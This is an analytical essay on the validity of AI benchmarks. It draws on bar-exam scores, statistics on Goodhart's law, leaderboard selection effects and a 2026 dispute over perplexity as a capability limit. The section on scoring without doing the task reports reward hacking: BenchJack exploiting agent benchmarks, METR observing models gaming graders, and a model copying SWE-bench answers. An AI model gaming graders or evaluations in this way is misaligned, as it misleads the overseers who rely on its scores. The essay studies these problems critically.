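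Existing studies establish that researchers concentrate on a few tests and that agent benchmarks cover real work unevenly, but they don't establish why. Showing that benchmarks steer research would require following similar abilities over time and checking whether research on one of them grew faster after it got a benchmark. Even then, growing interest in the ability might have led to both the benchmark and the research.

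### A field without shared tests

Critics of benchmarks seldom have to describe what research looks like without common ones. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) studied a field that comes close to this. Geospatial foundation models are AI models trained on satellite images and similar data. Other people can adapt these models for jobs such as mapping crops or floods. The researchers collected 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that they used 401 benchmarks. Of the 143 papers they could check, 50 used none of the ten most popular benchmarks.

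Even when papers did use the same benchmark, their results could conflict. One paper reported a score of 30.1 for a model called CROMA on a test of mapping cashew plantations, and another reported 62.2. The researchers may have set up the test differently, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell. Most repeated results agreed closely, but of the 252 results that at least two papers reported, 47 differed by 5 points or more. Someone choosing a model to map floods cannot tell from this literature which one is best.

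Surprisingly, the Gini coefficient for this field is 0.51, not far below the 0.60 of the median area in the older study. A field can therefore have a fairly high coefficient and still lack a common test, because a few benchmarks are popular and hundreds of others are hardly used. This is another reason not to treat a high coefficient as proof that a field has too few tests.

Shared tests let researchers compare their methods without having to trust each other's judgment. They also expose weak claims. Corley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the apparent advantage of geospatial models over ordinary image models shrank or vanished once the comparison held the data and image sizes constant. Koch and colleagues add that a public dataset lets poorer laboratories test their ideas without paying to collect and label the data. Nguyen points out that a score gives engineers something to improve,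 so they can keep the techniques that raise it and drop the rest.

Benchmarks in this role accompanied the past decade's advances in vision, language and protein structure. Lotfi and colleagues don't dispute this success, but they say benchmarks mostly benefited from ideas that other people had kept alive, such as neural networks. They are right that benchmarks need new ideas to test, and a field could run out of them. But without a common test, researchers would have found it harder to agree that a neglected idea worked better than its rivals.

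Researchers have also replaced benchmarks as they became less useful. They introduced Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, because the handwritten digits in the older MNIST had become too easy and too familiar. The language-model benchmarks in Cebrian and colleagues' registry fell into one category in 2016 and fourteen in 2024, including safety and the use of images. Organizational conditions have also become more common in benchmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers make up a growing share of AI research, although they concentrate on language models, multimodal systems and complex reasoning.

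Lotfi and colleagues are less positive about this, because researchers whose benchmark has become too easy tend to build another one and seldom ask whether a benchmark is the right method. That matches the third prediction of the hammer analogy. However, replacing an easy test with a harder one is sensible if the old test measured the right thing, and harmful if a benchmark was a poor choice to begin with. We can't distinguish these cases by counting new benchmarks.

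Continual learning, the ability to keep adapting to new data without expensive retraining, could be a better test of the steering claim. Nguyen suggests that AI systems remain poor at it partly because it has no strong benchmark. If researchers build one and progress soon speeds up, the lack of a benchmark was probably part of the problem. If progress stays slow despite plenty of work on the new benchmark, continual learning may simply be hard.

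## What can a benchmark score be evidence for?

Anyone who builds a benchmark for continual learning will have to show that a high score on it comes from continual learning. The same is true of any test named after an ability, including exams for people. In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) describe the speculation that followed about AI replacing lawyers, and reply that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

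The percentile itself was doubtful. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who take the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile among the attorneys. Even if the original percentile had been right, it would have described performance on an exam, while people wanted to know about legal work. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is said to measure, in this case a lawyer's competence.

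### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, advise evaluators to begin by writing down the claim they want to make. They should then decide whether it concerns a criterion, which somebody can observe directly, or a construct, which nobody can. Only then is it clear what evidence would connect the score to the claim. Someone with GPT-4's bar exam score might want to claim any of these things:

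- **The model will do about as well on next year's bar exam.** This is a criterion, and the test measured almost exactly the same thing. The evaluator needs to show that the questions covered the subjects on the exam and that the conditions will be similar.
- **A supervising lawyer will accept the model's legal memos.** This is also a criterion, but the exam didn't measure it. The evaluator needs evidence that models with higher exam scores write better memos, or has to argue that both depend on legal reasoning and then defend that argument too.
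- **The model reasons like a competent lawyer.** This is a construct, so no single observation can settle it. The evaluator needs several measures of legal reasoning that agree with one another, and a theory of how legal reasoning relates to other abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI researchers still lack explicit theories of this type.

The same score could be good evidence about performance on next year's exam but poor evidence about legal reasoning, so calling the exam valid or invalid makes little sense without naming the claim the score is meant to support. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

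A test can also be useful when nobody agrees on what it measures. If scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicted scores on textbook linear algebra, a teacher could use the first to estimate the second without deciding what mathematical reasoning is. Some psychologists treat every question about validity as part of construct validity, but Salaudeen and colleagues keep prediction separate for this reason.

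### From bar exam questions to a lawyer's work

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the important parts of what it is meant to measure. The National Conference of Bar Examiners argues for the content validity of its redesigned bar exam in *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). It surveyed how often newly licensed lawyers perform various tasks and how critical those tasks are. It used the results to identify eight areas of law and seven skills, including negotiation and advising clients. Separate multiple-choice questions make up 49% of the score, sets of questions about a shared scenario 21%, and longer written tasks 30%.

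Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate with an opponent. The new exam partly addresses this criticism by including questions about counseling. But those questions are short-answer or multiple-choice, so a candidate can pick the right advice without explaining it to a frightened client.

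The gap matters more when the candidate is a language model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the bar exam puts too much weight on knowledge of the law, which is what language models are good at. Examiners can assume that a law graduate has spent years dealing with people and can probably tell when a client is hiding something. A model could have the same legal knowledge without those abilities. Better grading helps only a little. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which Descrybe, a legal AI company, checked the reasoning behind each answer to 200 bar exam questions. That is more informative than checking the answers alone, but it still doesn't test how a model deals with a client.

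Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track an outcome or an accepted standard. For decades nobody had checked whether bar exam scores predict how well people practice law. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) compared new Nevada lawyers' exam results with ratings of their work by supervisors, peers and judges. Neither the multiple-choice nor the essay scores were closely related to the ratings. According to UC Law SF, a law school whose dean was one of the researchers, the study covered 524 lawyers, and nearly half of those who had failed at the first attempt did as well as or better than those who had passed.

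This is weaker evidence against the exam than it seems, because everyone in the study had passed in the end. Statisticians call this a restricted range. Suppose the correlation between exam score and quality of work among all candidates is *r*, and the spread of scores among licensed lawyers is a fraction *u* of the spread among all candidates. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the licensed lawyers will be

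$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation were 0.40 among all candidates, and scores were half as spread out among those who passed, a study of licensed lawyers would find a correlation of only 0.21. The lawyers also chose whether to take part, and Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, reports that 37% of the 1,414 eligible lawyers did. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that lawyers who passed with high scores are better than those who passed narrowly, but it can't show whether the exam keeps out people who would be incompetent.

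Even a strong correlation among people wouldn't show that exam scores predict how well an AI model does legal work, since a model may reach the same answers in a different way. To test that, someone would have to give several models both the exam and real legal assignments and compare the results. If all the models scored high on the exam, the restricted range would make a correlation hard to detect there too.

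Convergent validity is how closely scores on a test match scores on other tests of the same ability. In *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983), 485 applicants took both the bar exam and a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks. Klein concluded that the two measured "similar but not identical skills". Scores on a test should also match scores on tests of other abilities less closely, which psychologists call discriminant validity. If bar exam scores matched typing speed as closely as they matched scores on Klein's legal tasks, the exam might only be measuring who finishes in time.

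Many AI benchmarks do badly on this check. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or scores that differed too little between models, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. When the researchers used both format and concept to predict agreement between two benchmarks, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138).

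One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did better, because they were clearly distinct from tests of whether models refuse harmless ones, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

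Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability, which could raise scores on everything. Knowledge and reasoning might therefore be separate abilities that improve together, as height and vocabulary do in children. Safety benchmarks, in turn, may agree weakly with each other because "bias" covers several different things. The results show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures, but they don't always show what it does measure.

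Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting of the real work. A lawyer with a hard question can look things up, and has to find the relevant law before applying it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this part of the job. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 research questions, and AI agents answered them using tools for searching the web and court opinions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and its sources passed a check. The best of the 13 models answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard, at 55.77%.

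Scores were lower still on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), in which agents complete legal work using documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The best model passed 27.08% of the tasks. In China, too, *LexRubric* (2026) found that most strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation. A model can therefore do worse at legal work than people would expect from its exam score.

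But a score of 55.77% doesn't mean that the model is worse than a lawyer, who might not get full marks either. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports an earlier comparison on legal research questions, in which three specialist products and ChatGPT were all more accurate than lawyers doing the research by hand. Drozdov and colleagues used only questions with objective answers, which leaves out strategy, negotiation and advising clients. Critics say the bar exam leaves out the same parts of the job.

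### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

Claims about general ability need even more support than claims that an exam score shows competence in one profession. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare the benchmarks behind such claims to a museum in a Sesame Street book. Grover visits the museum, which supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but its door labeled "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark is also a finite collection, assembled in a particular place for particular reasons. They conclude that a high score cannot establish an open-ended ability such as language understanding, even if more tasks are added to the benchmark.

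They support this by looking at how people chose the benchmarks' contents. GLUE was a popular benchmark for "general language understanding". Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals, then dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks were all in English, and nobody had derived them from a theory of what understanding involves. The image-recognition test ImageNet took its categories from a dictionary-like database of English, and 45% of the pictures in one version came from the United States. Yet in 2021, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, the company called this an "important milestone toward general AI".

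Raji and colleagues would limit benchmarks to specific tasks with a clear context. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as analyzing a system's errors or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes.

Their argument is right about GLUE but too strong as a general rule. Every exam is a finite sample, but a well-chosen sample can tell us about the whole it comes from if that whole is defined. GLUE's designers never defined it. Desai and colleagues also found that a model that ranks high on one capability test tends to rank high on others with different names, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly general. That supports a modest claim about how models will rank on similar tests, but it doesn't show that the models understand language.

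### How often benchmark designers make the case

Raji and colleagues examined two famous benchmarks, which might have been unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The search began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers, selected the 445, and answered a list of questions about each.

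Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, a generous figure that includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than a third compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

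Bean and colleagues explain how reusing an exam as a benchmark can go wrong. Contestants in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on them and still fail on similar problems with awkward numbers. They consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, generally valid as a test of such problems, but question whether its scores are evidence of logical reasoning.

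The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and usually only one expert read each paper. Where two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A benchmark may be a good measure even if its designers never explained why, but anyone who wants to rely on it then has to show that it is.

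### Compass and certificate

Researchers who know about these problems still use benchmarks every day, and they aren't necessarily being careless. In the 2026 essay *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. A developer who uses a score as a compass wants to know which of two models is better, so only the order of the scores has to be right. Someone who uses it as a certificate wants to know whether a model is good enough, so the level of the score also has to be meaningful. The order can hold even when the level does not, as happened when researchers retested image classifiers on new pictures.

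A model's score on a legal benchmark can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual requirements on a set of legal tasks, but met all the requirements on only 14.2% of the tasks. A law firm couldn't use either figure to certify the model for its work until it knew which of the missed requirements would matter to a client.

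The ranking of models is usually more stable than their scores, but it can change too. In the results from Drozdov and colleagues, the same three models lead whether the grader demands a fully correct answer or gives partial credit, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves from ninth place to sixth with partial credit. Koyejo also warns that training aimed at a test can change the ranking, so a benchmark needs evidence that its ranking is a reliable guide.

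Koyejo connects the two uses to a distinction Michael Scriven drew in 1967, when writing about the evaluation of educational programs. Formative evaluation takes place during development and helps people improve what they are building. Summative evaluation comes at the end, when somebody has to judge whether it works. Problems arise when people use a score from formative work to make a summative judgment without collecting the extra evidence that judgment requires.

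Interviews with benchmark users fit this account. For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, including Koyejo, interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For researchers, a better score could be enough, and one said that an academic paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People in product and policy usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health.

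A bad score was also more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it released. This makes sense because a model that fails simple questions will probably fail at the job, while one that passes may still lack something the test didn't measure. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they show that many users already know a good score doesn't guarantee that a model can do the job.

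### One score, three decisions

Suppose a new model gives fully correct answers to 231 of the 413 questions on a legal research benchmark, or 56%. Three people want to use this result.

A developer is deciding whether to keep the training method that produced the model. The model from the old method got 215 questions right, or 52%. Both models answered the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. If the new model gained 40 questions that the old one had missed and lost 24 that the old one had got right, the net gain of 16 is twice its standard error of 8 (the square root of 40 + 24). That is reasonable evidence of an improvement on this test. If the developer instead treated the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, and the gain of 4 points could easily be luck. For this decision, the developer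 doesn't need to know what 56% means for a client. If the gain isn't real, the developer has wasted some money and a round of training, and can go back to the old method.

For a law firm thinking of buying the model, the level of the score matters, and so does the type of work. Among the models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, the average rate of fully correct answers was 44.2% in health law but 14.9% in family law, so a firm of divorce lawyers should expect much less than the overall score. The tool's value also depends on how long its answers take to check. Suppose a question takes a lawyer two hours without AI, and checking an answer always reveals whether it is wrong. If the 56% held for the firm's own questions and a check took half an hour, the average would be 0.5 + 0.44 × 2, or about 1.4 hours per question. If a check took an hour and a half, the average would be about 2.4 hours,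 and the firm would be better off without the tool. The benchmark doesn't measure checking time, but the firm can do so by trying the model on old cases. A bad purchase would mostly hurt the firm, through fees and wasted hours, although a client could lose a case if a mistake goes unnoticed.

A regulator has to decide whether a company may sell the model as a legal adviser to the public, with no lawyer checking its answers. A tenant facing eviction may leave out an important fact or misunderstand good advice, a problem researchers have already seen in a trial of medical advice. Attorneys wrote the benchmark's questions carefully, so the score doesn't show how often tenants would end up doing the right thing. Koyejo points out that a regulator can't try the product in private first, as a firm can, and that companies will tune their systems to any pass mark in the rules. Salaudeen and colleagues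 note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

Tenants lose their homes if the regulator approves a bad system, and people who can't afford a lawyer get no advice if it refuses a good one. In both cases the harm falls mainly on people who had no part in choosing the test or the pass mark.

Regulators have not solved this problem for human lawyers either. In 2023, Nevada Lawyer reported that the pass mark on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam was 133 in New York, 138 in Nevada and 139 in California, where it had been 144 until 2020. David Faigman, the dean who worked on the Nevada study, had asked a bar examiner whether California's higher pass mark meant that its lawyers were better than New York's, and neither of them had any data. From February 2027, Nevada will require 60 hours of supervised practice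 as well as written tests. An AI regulator could similarly at first let the model advise tenants only under a lawyer's supervision, and record how often the lawyer has to correct it.

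## Why does a score lose meaning once it becomes a target?

If a regulator set a pass mark for AI legal advisers, companies would work toward it. A score just above the mark would then be weaker evidence of competence than the same score from a company that had never heard of the test. Cheating is one possible reason, but a score can mislead even when everyone is honest.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

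In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with some measure of the money supply. If the bank then tries to control spending by controlling that measure, lenders and borrowers may change what they do, and spending may stop moving with the measure.

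The psychologist Donald Campbell worried more about damage to the activity itself. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his warning that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more reason they have to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart did, although the Campbell publication it lists dates from 1979.

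The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the idea with a campaign against rats in colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. The number of tails was then no longer a good measure of how many rats had been killed. Campbell's warning also applies, because the bounty gave people a reason to keep the city's rats alive.

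Strathern's claim would hold if models scored higher on a coding benchmark while their programming stayed the same. Campbell's would hold if the training made them worse programmers, perhaps by teaching them to write code that passes the tests but is otherwise unusable.

### Four ways for a score and an ability to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

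In the regressional form, anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. Similarly, a developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will probably get one that is both better and luckier than average.

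The extremal form appears when a measure works over the usual range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Suppose a benchmark has 500 math problems, and the answer key is wrong on 10 of them. Among models that score between 200 and 400, those with higher scores are usually better at math. But a model that solved every problem correctly would score 490, so a model that scores 497 must have matched at least seven of the key's errors.

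In the causal form, somebody raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, after which their scores on two related tests agree less closely. A developer could do the same by teaching a model to rule out implausible options in multiple-choice questions, which would raise its bar exam score without improving its legal knowledge.

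The adversarial form requires a second party with different aims, like the Hanoi rat catchers. A leaderboard's operator wants to show buyers which model is best, while each developer wants its own model to come first. Once developers know the scoring rule, they can look for whatever it rewards.

The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart described a relationship that changes when people act on it, whereas regressional error exists even if nobody reacts to the measure. Regressional error still belongs in any account of benchmarks, because it leads honest developers with sound tests to overrate their best models.

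### How much of a lead is luck?

The size of this error is easy to calculate in the simplest case Manheim and Garrabrant describe, where the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Suppose a developer trains several variants of a model. Each variant's score *S* is its true ability *A* plus noise *N*, which includes lucky guesses and the chance selection of test questions. Ability and noise are independent and normally distributed, with means *μ* and zero respectively.

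Under these assumptions, the best estimate of a variant's ability is a straight-line function of its score. The slope of the line is the covariance of *A* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Because the noise is independent of ability, the covariance is simply var(*A*), and the variance of the score is var(*A*) + var(*N*). Therefore

$$E[A \mid S] - \mu = \frac{\operatorname{var}(A)}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(N)}\,(S - \mu)$$

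The fraction is the share of a variant's lead over the average that we should expect to be real.

Now suppose there are 20 variants, their true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances are 1 and 4, so on average 1/5 of a variant's lead over the mean score reflects true ability. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will lead the mean by about 4.2 points, of which about 0.8 is real. If the developer gave the winner a fresh test of the same difficulty, most of its lead would probably vanish, even though nobody had cheated and the model hadn't changed.

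Noise of this size is realistic. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 500 questions right, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 2 points. With four times as many questions, the noise would fall to 1 point. The winner's apparent lead would shrink to 2.6 points, but half of it would be real, so the developer would end up with a better model and a less exaggerated score. Training more variants helps less. With 200 variants and the original test, the apparent lead would be 6.1 points and the real one 1.2.

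The calculation assumes that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. Variants with nearly the same training will get many of the same questions right by chance, and this shared luck can't put one ahead of the others.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form apparently the easiest to beat, because Bayes's rule gives the correction. In this example, the correction is to multiply the lead by 1/5. The developer can estimate the noise by testing the variants again. A customer who sees only the winner's score can't make the correction without knowing how noisy the test is and how many variants lost.

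### Rewarding only part of a job

A long enough test would make luck unimportant, but even a perfectly accurate score can do harm if it measures only part of a job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

In a simple version, the worker puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one. Each unit of effort brings a reward of *α*₁ or *α*₂, where *α*₂ might be nothing more than pride in the work. How tiring the job is depends only on the total, so the worker chooses the two amounts to maximize

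$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one leaves the cost *C* unchanged and gains the worker *α*₁ − *α*₂. If a bonus makes *α*₁ larger than *α*₂, the worker will therefore move every hour to the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a fixed wage, even when one task is easy to measure. They applied this to the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

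Suppose an AI developer divides its experts' time between improving a model's legal research and teaching it to notice when a client has misunderstood something. If sales depend on a legal research benchmark, the developer has a reason to move the experts to legal research. The score could then accurately measure the model's legal research, but the model could still be a worse adviser than one from a developer who ignored the benchmark.

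This conclusion depends on the two kinds of work competing. If better legal research also helped the model notice misunderstandings, rewarding one could improve both. That may happen more often with AI models than with tired teachers, since models that rank high on one capability test tend to rank high on others. But developers still have limited money and staff time, so they have to neglect something.

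### Publishing only the best result

The 20-variant example resembles what happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site allowed a few companies to test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

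The statistical method behind the scores assumes an unbiased sample of results, and companies violate that assumption when they withhold their weaker ones. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several private variants on the real site and found that this could give an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. In that case var(*A*) is zero, so the formula gives a true share of zero and the whole lead is luck.

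The 100-point figure comes from a simulation and depends on how much the variants differ and how noisy the votes are, so it does not estimate how much any company gained. When the variants differ, some of the gain is real, and users get a better model than if the company had released one at random. An operator could remove most of the exaggeration by letting companies choose a variant privately and then scoring it only on new votes.

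### Training for the kind of test

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, compare this to coaching students for an exam. They warn that a benchmark may begin to measure familiarity with its structure instead of the ability it was made to test. For example, a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" without getting better at recognizing when it is wrong. This could raise its score if the grader rewards modest wording.

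Koyejo points out that such training distorts comparisons because some developers do more of it than others, though it isn't cheating. Suppose two models know the same amount of law, and one then practices on 50,000 exam-style questions and scores 6 points higher. The lead is real for someone who wants exam answers, but a law firm that wants legal memos shouldn't pay extra for it unless the practice also taught the model some law. Researchers can partly correct for the difference by giving both models the same practice before the test.

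### Scoring without doing the task

AI agents can sometimes get a high score without doing the task because of a weakness in the grader or the test setup. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor called BenchJack to look for such weaknesses in ten popular agent benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing and other computer work. It reported 219 distinct flaws and found a way to exploit all ten benchmarks. On nine, it achieved a near-perfect score without solving a single task.

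After one round of fixes to the benchmarks, most of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and two of them had no exploitable tasks left after three rounds. The other benchmarks had weaknesses in their basic design that small repairs couldn't remove. Koyejo cites another 2026 audit, which found that ordinary mistakes in tasks can also change the ranking of models.

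BenchJack searched for exploits, so its results show which ones are possible, not how often models use them. Wang, Li and colleagues describe earlier incidents that give some evidence of frequency. METR observed reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had a reported score of 81.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from existing solutions. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%. Neither case shows how often models in general cheat, and newer models may behave differently. Developers can check run records for signs of cheating, but Wang, Li and colleagues cite several studies that found such checks unreliable.

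The selection formula also fails under reward hacking because it assumes normally distributed noise. Such noise almost never produces an enormous error, but a model that fools the grader can get a nearly perfect score with no skill. Suppose each of 20 variants has a 5% chance of having learned to fool the grader, regardless of its ability. The chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That variant will come first, though on average it will be no better than the others. With 100 variants, the chance is above 99%, so a wider search makes the developer more likely to pick a model of average ability.

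El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is extreme. They call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The search among 100 variants is an example of the weak form. It would be an example of the strong form if the variants that fooled the grader were also worse at the task.

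### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a measure that nobody had yet made into a target. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *pₜ* to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, then

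$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text.

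Pachocki reported that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He suggested that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

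Perplexity has some advantages over an ordinary benchmark. A model can't achieve low perplexity on varied new text by mastering one type of question. Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling it "a natural metric to track".

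Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

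Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Developers want their models to look strong on a leaderboard, but they would want them to look weak under a limit. According to 凤凰网, he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss got worse but the model stayed as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero.

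Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. This is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described, but with a penalty instead of a bonus, because developers would again shift their effort to whatever the penalty doesn't cover. Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

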